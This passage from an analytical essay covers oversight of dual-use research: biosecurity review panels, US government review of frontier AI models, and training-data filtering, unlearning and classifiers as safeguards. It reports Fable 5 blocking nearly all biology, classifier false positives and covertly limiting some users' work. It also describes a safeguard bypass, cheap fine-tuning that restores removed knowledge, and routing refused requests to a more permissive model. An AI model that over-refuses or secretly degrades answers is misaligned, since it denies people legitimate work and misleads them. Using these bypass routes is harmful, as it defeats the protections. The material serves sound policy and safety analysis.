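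The new body is an attempt to fix a weakness in earlier oversight. Reason (2025) reports that a previous federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, partly because the funding agencies chose what to send it. The new body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. But scientists seeking grants still make the first judgement about their own work, and the funding agencies set up the body that checks it. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". Reason notes that creating a public overseer outside the funding department would require an act of Congress.

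The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the review body, mid-November for guidance to institutions and mid-January 2027 for the institutions' own committees. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work stays in force until the system is working, so any delay in setting it up also delays the research.

### Twenty judges and one mistake

Fouchier and Kawaoka reached similar results separately, as scientists often do. When several groups have the same finding, the least cautious one can decide for everyone by releasing it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if every group wants only the common good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid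 too much by valuing the item more highly than everyone else did.

Suppose 20 groups have a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. With five groups it would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%.

The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a norm against acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* lists three ways to follow it: decide as a group, talk to the others before acting, or defer to what they believe or do. The choice of rule matters a good deal. In the table, each group also has a 5% chance of mistaking a safe and useful result for a dangerous one.

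| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous result gets out | Chance that a useful result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 64% | Almost zero |
| One group decides for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| A majority must agree to publish | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Every group must agree to publish | Almost zero | 64% |

Majority voting looks almost perfect here because the groups make their mistakes independently. Real reviewers often read the same evidence and share the same blind spots, and they may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. If there was a right answer about Fouchier's paper, at least six of the board's 18 voting members got it wrong. With an error rate of one in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of just five independent groups would publish.

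Groups can also learn from each other's silence, as discussed in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a group starts out undecided and then judges a result safe, with a 5% chance of error. If it knows that one equally reliable group has looked at the same result and decided not to publish, the two judgements cancel out and the odds are even again. If two such groups have decided not to publish, the odds are 19 to 1 that the result is dangerous. This works only if the group knows why the others are silent, since they may not have finished their experiments.

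The last row of the table shows the opposite error, in which one cautious party can block useful work. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects to how often people invoke the curse to stop others from acting, and argues that acting without everyone's consent is mostly beneficial. In an example of excessive caution from biology, the American government paused funding in October 2014 for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS, a severe respiratory disease. The pause also stopped scientists from adapting the MERS virus to mice, which they needed to do to test vaccines and treatments, and officials soon had to make exceptions.

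A review body has a reason to be too cautious unless somebody also counts the research it blocks. Its reviewers will be widely blamed if they approve research that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice if they delay a vaccine by two years. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by requiring the new body to report publicly each year on its recommendations.

### Conferences and laboratories as reviewers

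AI research had little dual-use review before 2020. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, and many machine-learning studies have no participants. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, and introduced ethics reviews for papers that raised concerns among the regular reviewers. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Later versions also include a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

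These measures make authors think about misuse, but they come at the end of a project, as the bird flu board's review did. Many authors also post their papers online before the conference decides, so rejection denies them some prestige but doesn't keep the result from anyone.

The Partnership on AI, the nonprofit Horvitz mentioned in his editorial, issued recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier and to praise researchers who identify harmful ones. It also asked conferences to create a separate review process for risky papers, which makes sense because an expert on neural networks may know little about fraud or pathogens. The Partnership could only recommend these steps, so a laboratory that skipped them would face no penalty.

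The companies that build the most capable models have gone further in setting rules for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each company defines capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. A typical threshold is the ability to substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached such a threshold.

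A threshold for a model serves roughly the same purpose as the list of agents did for experiments, which is to mark when people should stop and look harder. But checking a virus against a list takes minutes, while even after Active Site's long trial it was uncertain how much a model helps a novice. The model's developer also writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules incorporates the familiar argument that somebody else will do it anyway, by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

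Company rules also cover only part of the field. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes general language models, which a few rich companies build, from biological design tools, which many academic groups develop and share openly. Sandbrink expects language models mainly to help less skilled people misuse biology, and design tools to increase the worst harm that skilled people could do. He therefore recommends outside tests before a language model is released, but review before, during and after a design tool is developed.

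In practice, the design tools seem to get less review. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The 2026 policy does not fill this gap, because it generally does not regulate purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a new interagency group that will follow developments in AI and biology, but monitoring is much weaker than the review a laboratory experiment would receive.

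### The American government as reviewer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that asked officials to design a voluntary system for checking such models. It works like this:

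1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who get early access, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

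The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Lawfare reports that a draft had given the government 90 days, and that some people involved had feared a voluntary review could become a licence in practice.

Ten days later the government took a much stronger step. A US official quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. The department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

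Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that defenders made such requests every day. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

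Anthropic was appealing to marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, and if its description was accurate, the case for withdrawal was weak. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account. With the bird flu papers, they could read the board's reasons and the dissent.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the controls on Anthropic were relaxed and that Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July. A week later OpenAI got approval to release GPT-5.6 generally. A model from the same series helped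 find the PHP flaws in August, so holding back such models also hinders defenders.

Critics with different politics concluded that the system was voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call it a de facto licensing regime. The order compels nobody, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best models overnight will think carefully before refusing a request.

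The government finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose who had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass published tests and an attacker could learn from them what officials fear. Secrecy is much harder to justify for deadlines, criteria and rights of appeal.

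### Where the biological model fits badly

| | Biology under the 2026 policy | Companies' own rules | The US framework for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | Work that could make a biological agent more dangerous | A model that may reach the company's threshold | A model that may pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Who judges first | The researcher and the institution | The developer | The developer, if it asks for a review, then the NSA |
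| Who can refuse | The funder | The company's leaders | Nobody under the order, but the government has used export controls |
| What the public learns | An annual report on recommendations | Whatever the company publishes | Very little so far |

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a list of biological agents. When a biologist proposes one experiment on one virus, a committee can imagine most of what might go wrong. That is harder with a model that will write poems, repair software and answer questions about toxins for hundreds of millions of people. Reviewers can test for a few dangers they already have in mind, as the American framework does with cyberattacks, but a model that passes could still be dangerous in biology. The 2026 biology policy also replaced its list with a judgement about risk, but its reviewers still have a specific experiment to assess.

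Biological review is enforced mostly through funding, but AI companies mostly pay for their own research. Even in biology, according to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. American courts rarely allow the government to forbid a publication in advance, which limits what any reviewer could do about an AI paper. Export controls applied to Anthropic because it was giving foreigners access to a product, and officials designed such controls to regulate trade, not to weigh the risks and benefits of research.

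Private companies are also starting to review other people's science. Bettelheim and Owens describe five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. A university committee would have seen a proposal and known the applicants, but Anthropic had to judge from account details and conversations, and it concedes that intentions are hard to determine.

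Companies judging their own models have a conflict of interest, since a finding of danger can delay a product worth billions. They also know their models best, so excluding them would make the review worse. An outside body could set the thresholds and repeat a sample of the tests, much as the new biology body can audit researchers who report no concerns. The outside body would need people who understand the models and do not expect to work for the companies soon, and there may not be many of them.

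Governments also have other interests. The NSA, which decides what counts as a covered model, breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at finding flaws is both useful and worrying to it. The order requires protections on how officials use the models they receive, but outsiders cannot check them. The Center for American Progress also fears political favouritism, such as an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. The US administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it restricted the company's models, which gave people a reason to doubt its motives even if the danger was real.

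The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This is sensible for models that run on a company's own computers. Anthropic switched its models off in a day and restored them within three weeks, so a court could reverse a mistaken order before it did lasting damage. The arrangement would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because any review has to finish before release, and the developers most likely to publish weights had largely not seen the rules.

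## Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, or guarding its use

A review can delay a model's release, but by then the developer has usually finished training it. Developers can deal with hazardous knowledge earlier, when they decide what the model will learn. Here too, they can restrict the knowledge by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or manage the risks by letting the model learn it and controlling who can use that knowledge and for what.

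### How data filtering works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering means removing hazardous documents from the collection before pretraining. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to find the hazardous ones using little computation per document.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give an unusually detailed public account. They wanted models that knew nothing about topics close to biological weapons. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they worked with a stand-in, a public collection of 24,453 documents about subjects such as virology and bioterrorism that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

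1. An AI model drew up a list of technical terms from those documents. Software then searched the whole training collection for them and passed any document with fewer than two, which was almost 92% of the collection.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored each remaining document. The filter removed those that scored above a set threshold and kept the rest.

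The second stage uses a classifier because keywords alone can't distinguish a hospital leaflet from a paper on bioweapons when both mention pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For a more lenient version, they used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so any difference between the models came from what the text contained.

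It is difficult to test whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because a model can sometimes guess the right answer from the way the options are written. The standard benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, and always choosing the longest would score 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

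The tests are less informative about the loss of knowledge within biology. To check that harmless biology had survived, the researchers used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous topics. A legitimate user would be most likely to notice a gap in those subjects.

Filtering also creates a hazard, because the removed documents are a sorted collection of the material that worried the developer. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the removed documents.

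### Filtering and unlearning under attack

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training. This is the main way a model could learn dangerous knowledge that its developers kept from it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the stand-in documents. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words.

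Those earlier safeguards included *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. In one leading method, circuit breaking, developers train the model further so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing while harmless text leaves it unchanged. This worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the weights. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, probably because unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

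Ten thousand steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The stand-in documents and their test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of actually dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That difficulty protects the model only until somebody compiles such a collection and shares it.

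The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use hazardous text that somebody supplies, even if its weights are unaltered. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer them but did well when given the summaries. A model that can search the web may find such text by itself. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood everything the researchers tried.

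They point out that a person who can find the text can also read it, so the model may add little. This is reassuring for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that can barely hold a conversation, but less so for one that could explain the paper, adapt its method to the available equipment and work out why an experiment failed.

Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. They also tried mixing invented biology into the training text, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because it taught them what a biology answer looks like.

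A more promising addition is to train against the unwanted knowledge while the model is still learning everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and repeatedly interrupted the process to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. To restore the knowledge, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. However, the model had only a billion parameters, and the subject was medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It is uncertain whether the method could suppress a narrow hazard without damaging the useful medical knowledge around it.

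### Biological models trained without viruses

Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually release the weights. Developers have preferred to filter the training data as a safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

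Filtering genetic sequences out of training data is easier to specify than filtering text, because public databases already label sequences by species. But its effects may not last. Maiwald and colleagues report that a team led by James Black fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the team could not measure how much of the difference fine-tuning had removed.

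Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, made that comparison with their own protein models. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at each size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data.

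Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein's function and were scored by how well their rankings matched laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, while the filtered and unfiltered versions improved equally on other proteins.

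Most of the average loss in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models performed best on those and so had the furthest to fall. On the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. A developer who reported only the average could easily give the impression that the filter had removed knowledge about flu.

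Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored every model's average performance and cost only $47 to $79, even for the largest model. The data was easy to find because most viral sequences are already public.

The cost of restoring the missing knowledge rose with model size, which offers some hope for larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring the knowledge in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $8,000 at most. The rise from 150 million to 650 million parameters was much steeper, and at that rate the cost would be perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Either sum would deter a casual user but not a government. Such a long extrapolation from a few small models is only a rough guide, and it may not apply to language models.

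Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to models or to the data. They acknowledge that this finding is an information hazard, so they withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code when they published it. Their results support Yassif's proposal to manage access to new pathogen data before anyone trains on it. Anyone who downloads public sequences can undo a filter that excludes them, but filtering might remain effective for years if few people hold the data.

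### Guarding a model that has the knowledge

The alternative is to leave the knowledge in and guard its use. Developers combine several safeguards, because each fails in some cases.

*Refusal training* comes after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines similar requests. This stops most casual misuse, but the knowledge remains in the model, and determined people have repeatedly found ways to extract it.

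*Classifiers* are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds them. With advice from outside experts, staff write rules that distinguish permitted from restricted content. They then generate training examples from the rules and test the resulting classifier. It is meant to catch both clearly harmful and dual-use requests, with a safety margin that also catches some requests that are very probably harmless. When the classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead.

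In *account monitoring*, the provider looks for patterns that no single request would reveal, which requires keeping records. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the same checks on a business customer's own storage. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it is of little use for judging how common dangerous research is.

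*Vetted access* gives approved users a version with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly allows only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners to use its cyber models without restrictions.

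This is the tiered scheme of the Paraphrase Project applied to a general-purpose model, except that Anthropic never hands over the model itself.

Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches by separating hazardous knowledge within the model itself. *Modular pretraining*, which Maiwald and colleagues mention as an alternative to filtering, confines this knowledge to a small group of parameters. The developer can delete these from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps hazardous text in the training data but labels it with a special marker. The model learns to give hazardous answers only when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions otherwise. Ordinary users get the model without the marker. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, this method seems better suited to models that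 the developer hosts.

### Five cases of worrying research

Classifiers work best when hazardous requests look different from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases in which the two often looked alike. All involved working scientists, and the company does not allege that any of them meant harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

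| Research | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later edited some of the research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, disable immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
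| Compiling an atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Helped build both | Mostly allowed it, by design |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and its progress reports | Mostly allowed it, by design |

In the bird flu case, the safeguards worked roughly as intended. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with older models that could offer little more than clerical help. The chikungunya case is less encouraging. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer had also arranged for requests that Claude would refuse to go to a competitor's more permissive model, so safeguards on one company's model protect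 the public only to the extent that other companies guard models of similar ability.

The last three cases show a different weakness. Anthropic built its classifier to keep beginners away from known biological weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules. The venom project, for example, was meant to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its atlas also covered toxins that cause paralysis. Because intent is so hard to determine in such technical work, Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

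In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, not for the science. If the same work had come from a permitted country, the company would have needed another reason to object. Where researchers live is a poor guide to their intentions, though hiding their location is a reason to look more closely.

All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which also sells the trusted access it recommends. But a company that wanted only to promote its safeguards would be unlikely to report that they failed to block three of the five cases. None of the five involved Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic does not regard them as evidence of an imminent threat. The cases also do not show how common such research is. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

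### What legitimate users lose

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who would use it well. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom. A model trained without any information on venom would be less useful to poisoners, but also to scientists looking for similar drugs. Guarding the use of knowledge avoids this problem, at least in principle, because vetted scientists can still use everything the model has learned.

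In practice, guarding has greatly restricted what biologists can do with AI models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, reasoning that this let everyone else use the model weeks or months earlier. An August update cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable remained unusable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would be limited to its less capable Opus models for the time being. When the company restored Fable after the government's order, its new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as Anthropic acknowledged.

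Such mistakes are common because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop 95 dangerous requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it stops will be harmless. Reducing the false alarms by 85% would leave about 1,500, still roughly sixteen for every dangerous request stopped. The provider can reduce them further by loosening the classifier, but it will then miss more dangerous requests.

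Vetted access is supposed to solve this by considering who is asking as well as what they ask, but the life sciences programme was slow to open. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the first participants had enrolled, in partnership with the US government, and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic has since expanded the programme. Virologists in poorer countries will probably wait longer, as Carter and Butchello feared would happen with biological tools.

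Safeguards do the most damage to research when users cannot see them, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a worse answer may build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 originally limited some work on developing AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

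A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied to it later, and this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and give trusted users a separate database of it to consult. The public version would have much less hazardous knowledge to reveal if its safeguards failed. A virologist might find the database clumsier than a model that had learned the subject, but still better than having no access.

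### Public weights and the missing pieces

Most of the safeguards work only if the developer keeps the model's weights private. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without classifiers or account monitoring, and can cheaply undo refusal training by fine-tuning. Filtering the training data is therefore the stronger choice for a model that the developer intends to publish. Reversing it may cost less than $100, but an attacker still needs some skill and the right data. Honest users also do not undo filtering when they adapt the model to their own work, as they can with circuit breaking.

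Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a guarded model either. Competitors can collect its answers in bulk and train their own models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help someone gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses of distillation, but the finding is plausible because the copy acquires a general ability to reason that it can apply to whatever it already knows.

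That finding bears on the hardest question about filtering, which is whether a model that reasons well enough could work out what its developers left out. The evidence from the small models is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, it recovered 63% of its original shortfall on one set of viral tests and 33% on another, so it could infer part of the missing knowledge from permitted material. But it generally needed data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

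None of these models reasons as the strongest models of late 2026 do. The largest filtered language model discussed here has 6.9 billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. It still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is good evidence about what such a model can memorise but almost no evidence about what a much more capable model could deduce.

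Whether to remove dangerous knowledge or guard its use probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts, such as which mutations let a certain virus spread through the air, have to be found by experiment. Without the results, a model can at best list guesses for somebody to test. Methods are easier to reconstruct. Given freely available design tools, Mythos 5.1 produced proteins that attach to chosen targets, and nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10–15%. It had certainly learned a lot of biology, but it could not have copied the designs from its training data if they were new.

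A filter also cannot remove something nobody has written down. Models discovered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, so there were no documents the companies could have deleted to prevent this. A filter broad enough to prevent such discoveries would cover much of mathematics, as would a ban on code-breaking research. For the most capable models, filtering can remove known recipes and make a stolen copy harder to misuse, but the main protection has to come from controlling who uses the model and for what. Classifiers can't enforce those controls alone, since the venom and toxin cases show how easily a new hazard can fall outside rules written for old ones.

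## When the hazardous knowledge is AI capability itself

A developer can filter out papers about viruses because someone can specify what they contain. Listing everything that might help people build a more capable AI model would be much harder, and few developers would want to remove that information. Some researchers nevertheless consider this knowledge hazardous. A more capable model can help with harmful tasks as well as useful ones, and faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control such models. The people who gain the knowledge are usually other AI developers, most of whom mean no harm.

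### Methods, files and benchmark results

Three of Bostrom's kinds of information hazard apply to capability research. A training method can be an idea hazard, and model weights and training code can be data hazards. A striking benchmark result can be an attention hazard, because it draws attention to an approach that works even if it reveals no method.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The company did not publish the training method or the weights, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But its announcement included graphs showing that accuracy rose as the model spent longer thinking, so rivals learned that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and programming tests, and published its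 weights and a description of how it was trained. Mark Chen of OpenAI acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

DeepSeek may already have been working on the problem, so nobody can tell how much the announcement helped. But keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a lead of a few months at most. Companies can keep methods and weights secret, but they sell models by showing how good they are, so they are least likely to withhold the results that encourage imitation.

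### MIRI's case for silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. In November 2018, it announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

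MIRI's researchers could not tell whether a theory of alignment would also help people build more capable systems. They thought it might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want everyone to have an alignment theory like that. But it might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Publishing an alignment theory of that kind might speed up the development of dangerous systems years later. MIRI thought this uncertainty justified delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

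Secrecy was also supposed to help researchers think. Some MIRI staff had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers before releasing it more widely.

Several of MIRI's other reasons for not publishing had little to do with hazards. Its early ideas were too muddled to be much use to outsiders, and writing them up took time. MIRI expected that withholding its work would make it substantially harder to recruit, get useful criticism, collaborate and persuade donors to support it. It also conceded that the danger of advancing AI capabilities mattered less if powerful AI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it.

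The evidence that secrecy improved MIRI's research came from its own researchers, and outsiders had no results to compare. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its private research had largely failed. By the time of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it had turned towards policy and public outreach. Ambitious research often fails, so the failure does not show that secrecy was to blame. But other researchers could not examine the failed approaches in detail, and some may have spent time repeating them.

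### When safety research speeds up capability

MIRI worried about what its theories might lead to, while critics of later safety research point to something that has already happened. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from human judgements. People compared pairs of the system's attempts at a task, and it learned to produce the kind they preferred. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to specify in code. The researchers hoped the method would help people communicate their goals to more powerful systems.

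Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, appeared later that year and attracted a great deal of money to the field. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that it did not speed up progress much, because developers would soon have found other ways to make their models useful.

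The disagreement is mostly about whether developers would have had the knowledge anyway. But even a result that does speed up capability can be worth publishing. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 60 months, and safety researchers need 72 months to prepare for it, which leaves them 12 months short. A paper that saves safety researchers 6 months and developers 2 would reduce the shortfall to 8 months. If it instead saved developers 8 months, the shortfall would grow to 14.

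If the paper is withheld, a few safety researchers might still save some time by using it, while developers would get no help. If those researchers could save 3 months, the shortfall would be 9 months, slightly worse than publishing in the first case and much better than publishing in the second. In this example, publication is better as long as it saves developers less than 3 months. Nobody can measure these time savings well, and MIRI's point was that researchers can't predict them. But the method of learning from human judgements suggests asking whether a result only helps people find and limit dangerous behaviour or also makes a product better. If it also improves a product, companies will adopt it quickly and it will probably affect capability more.

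### Development behind closed doors

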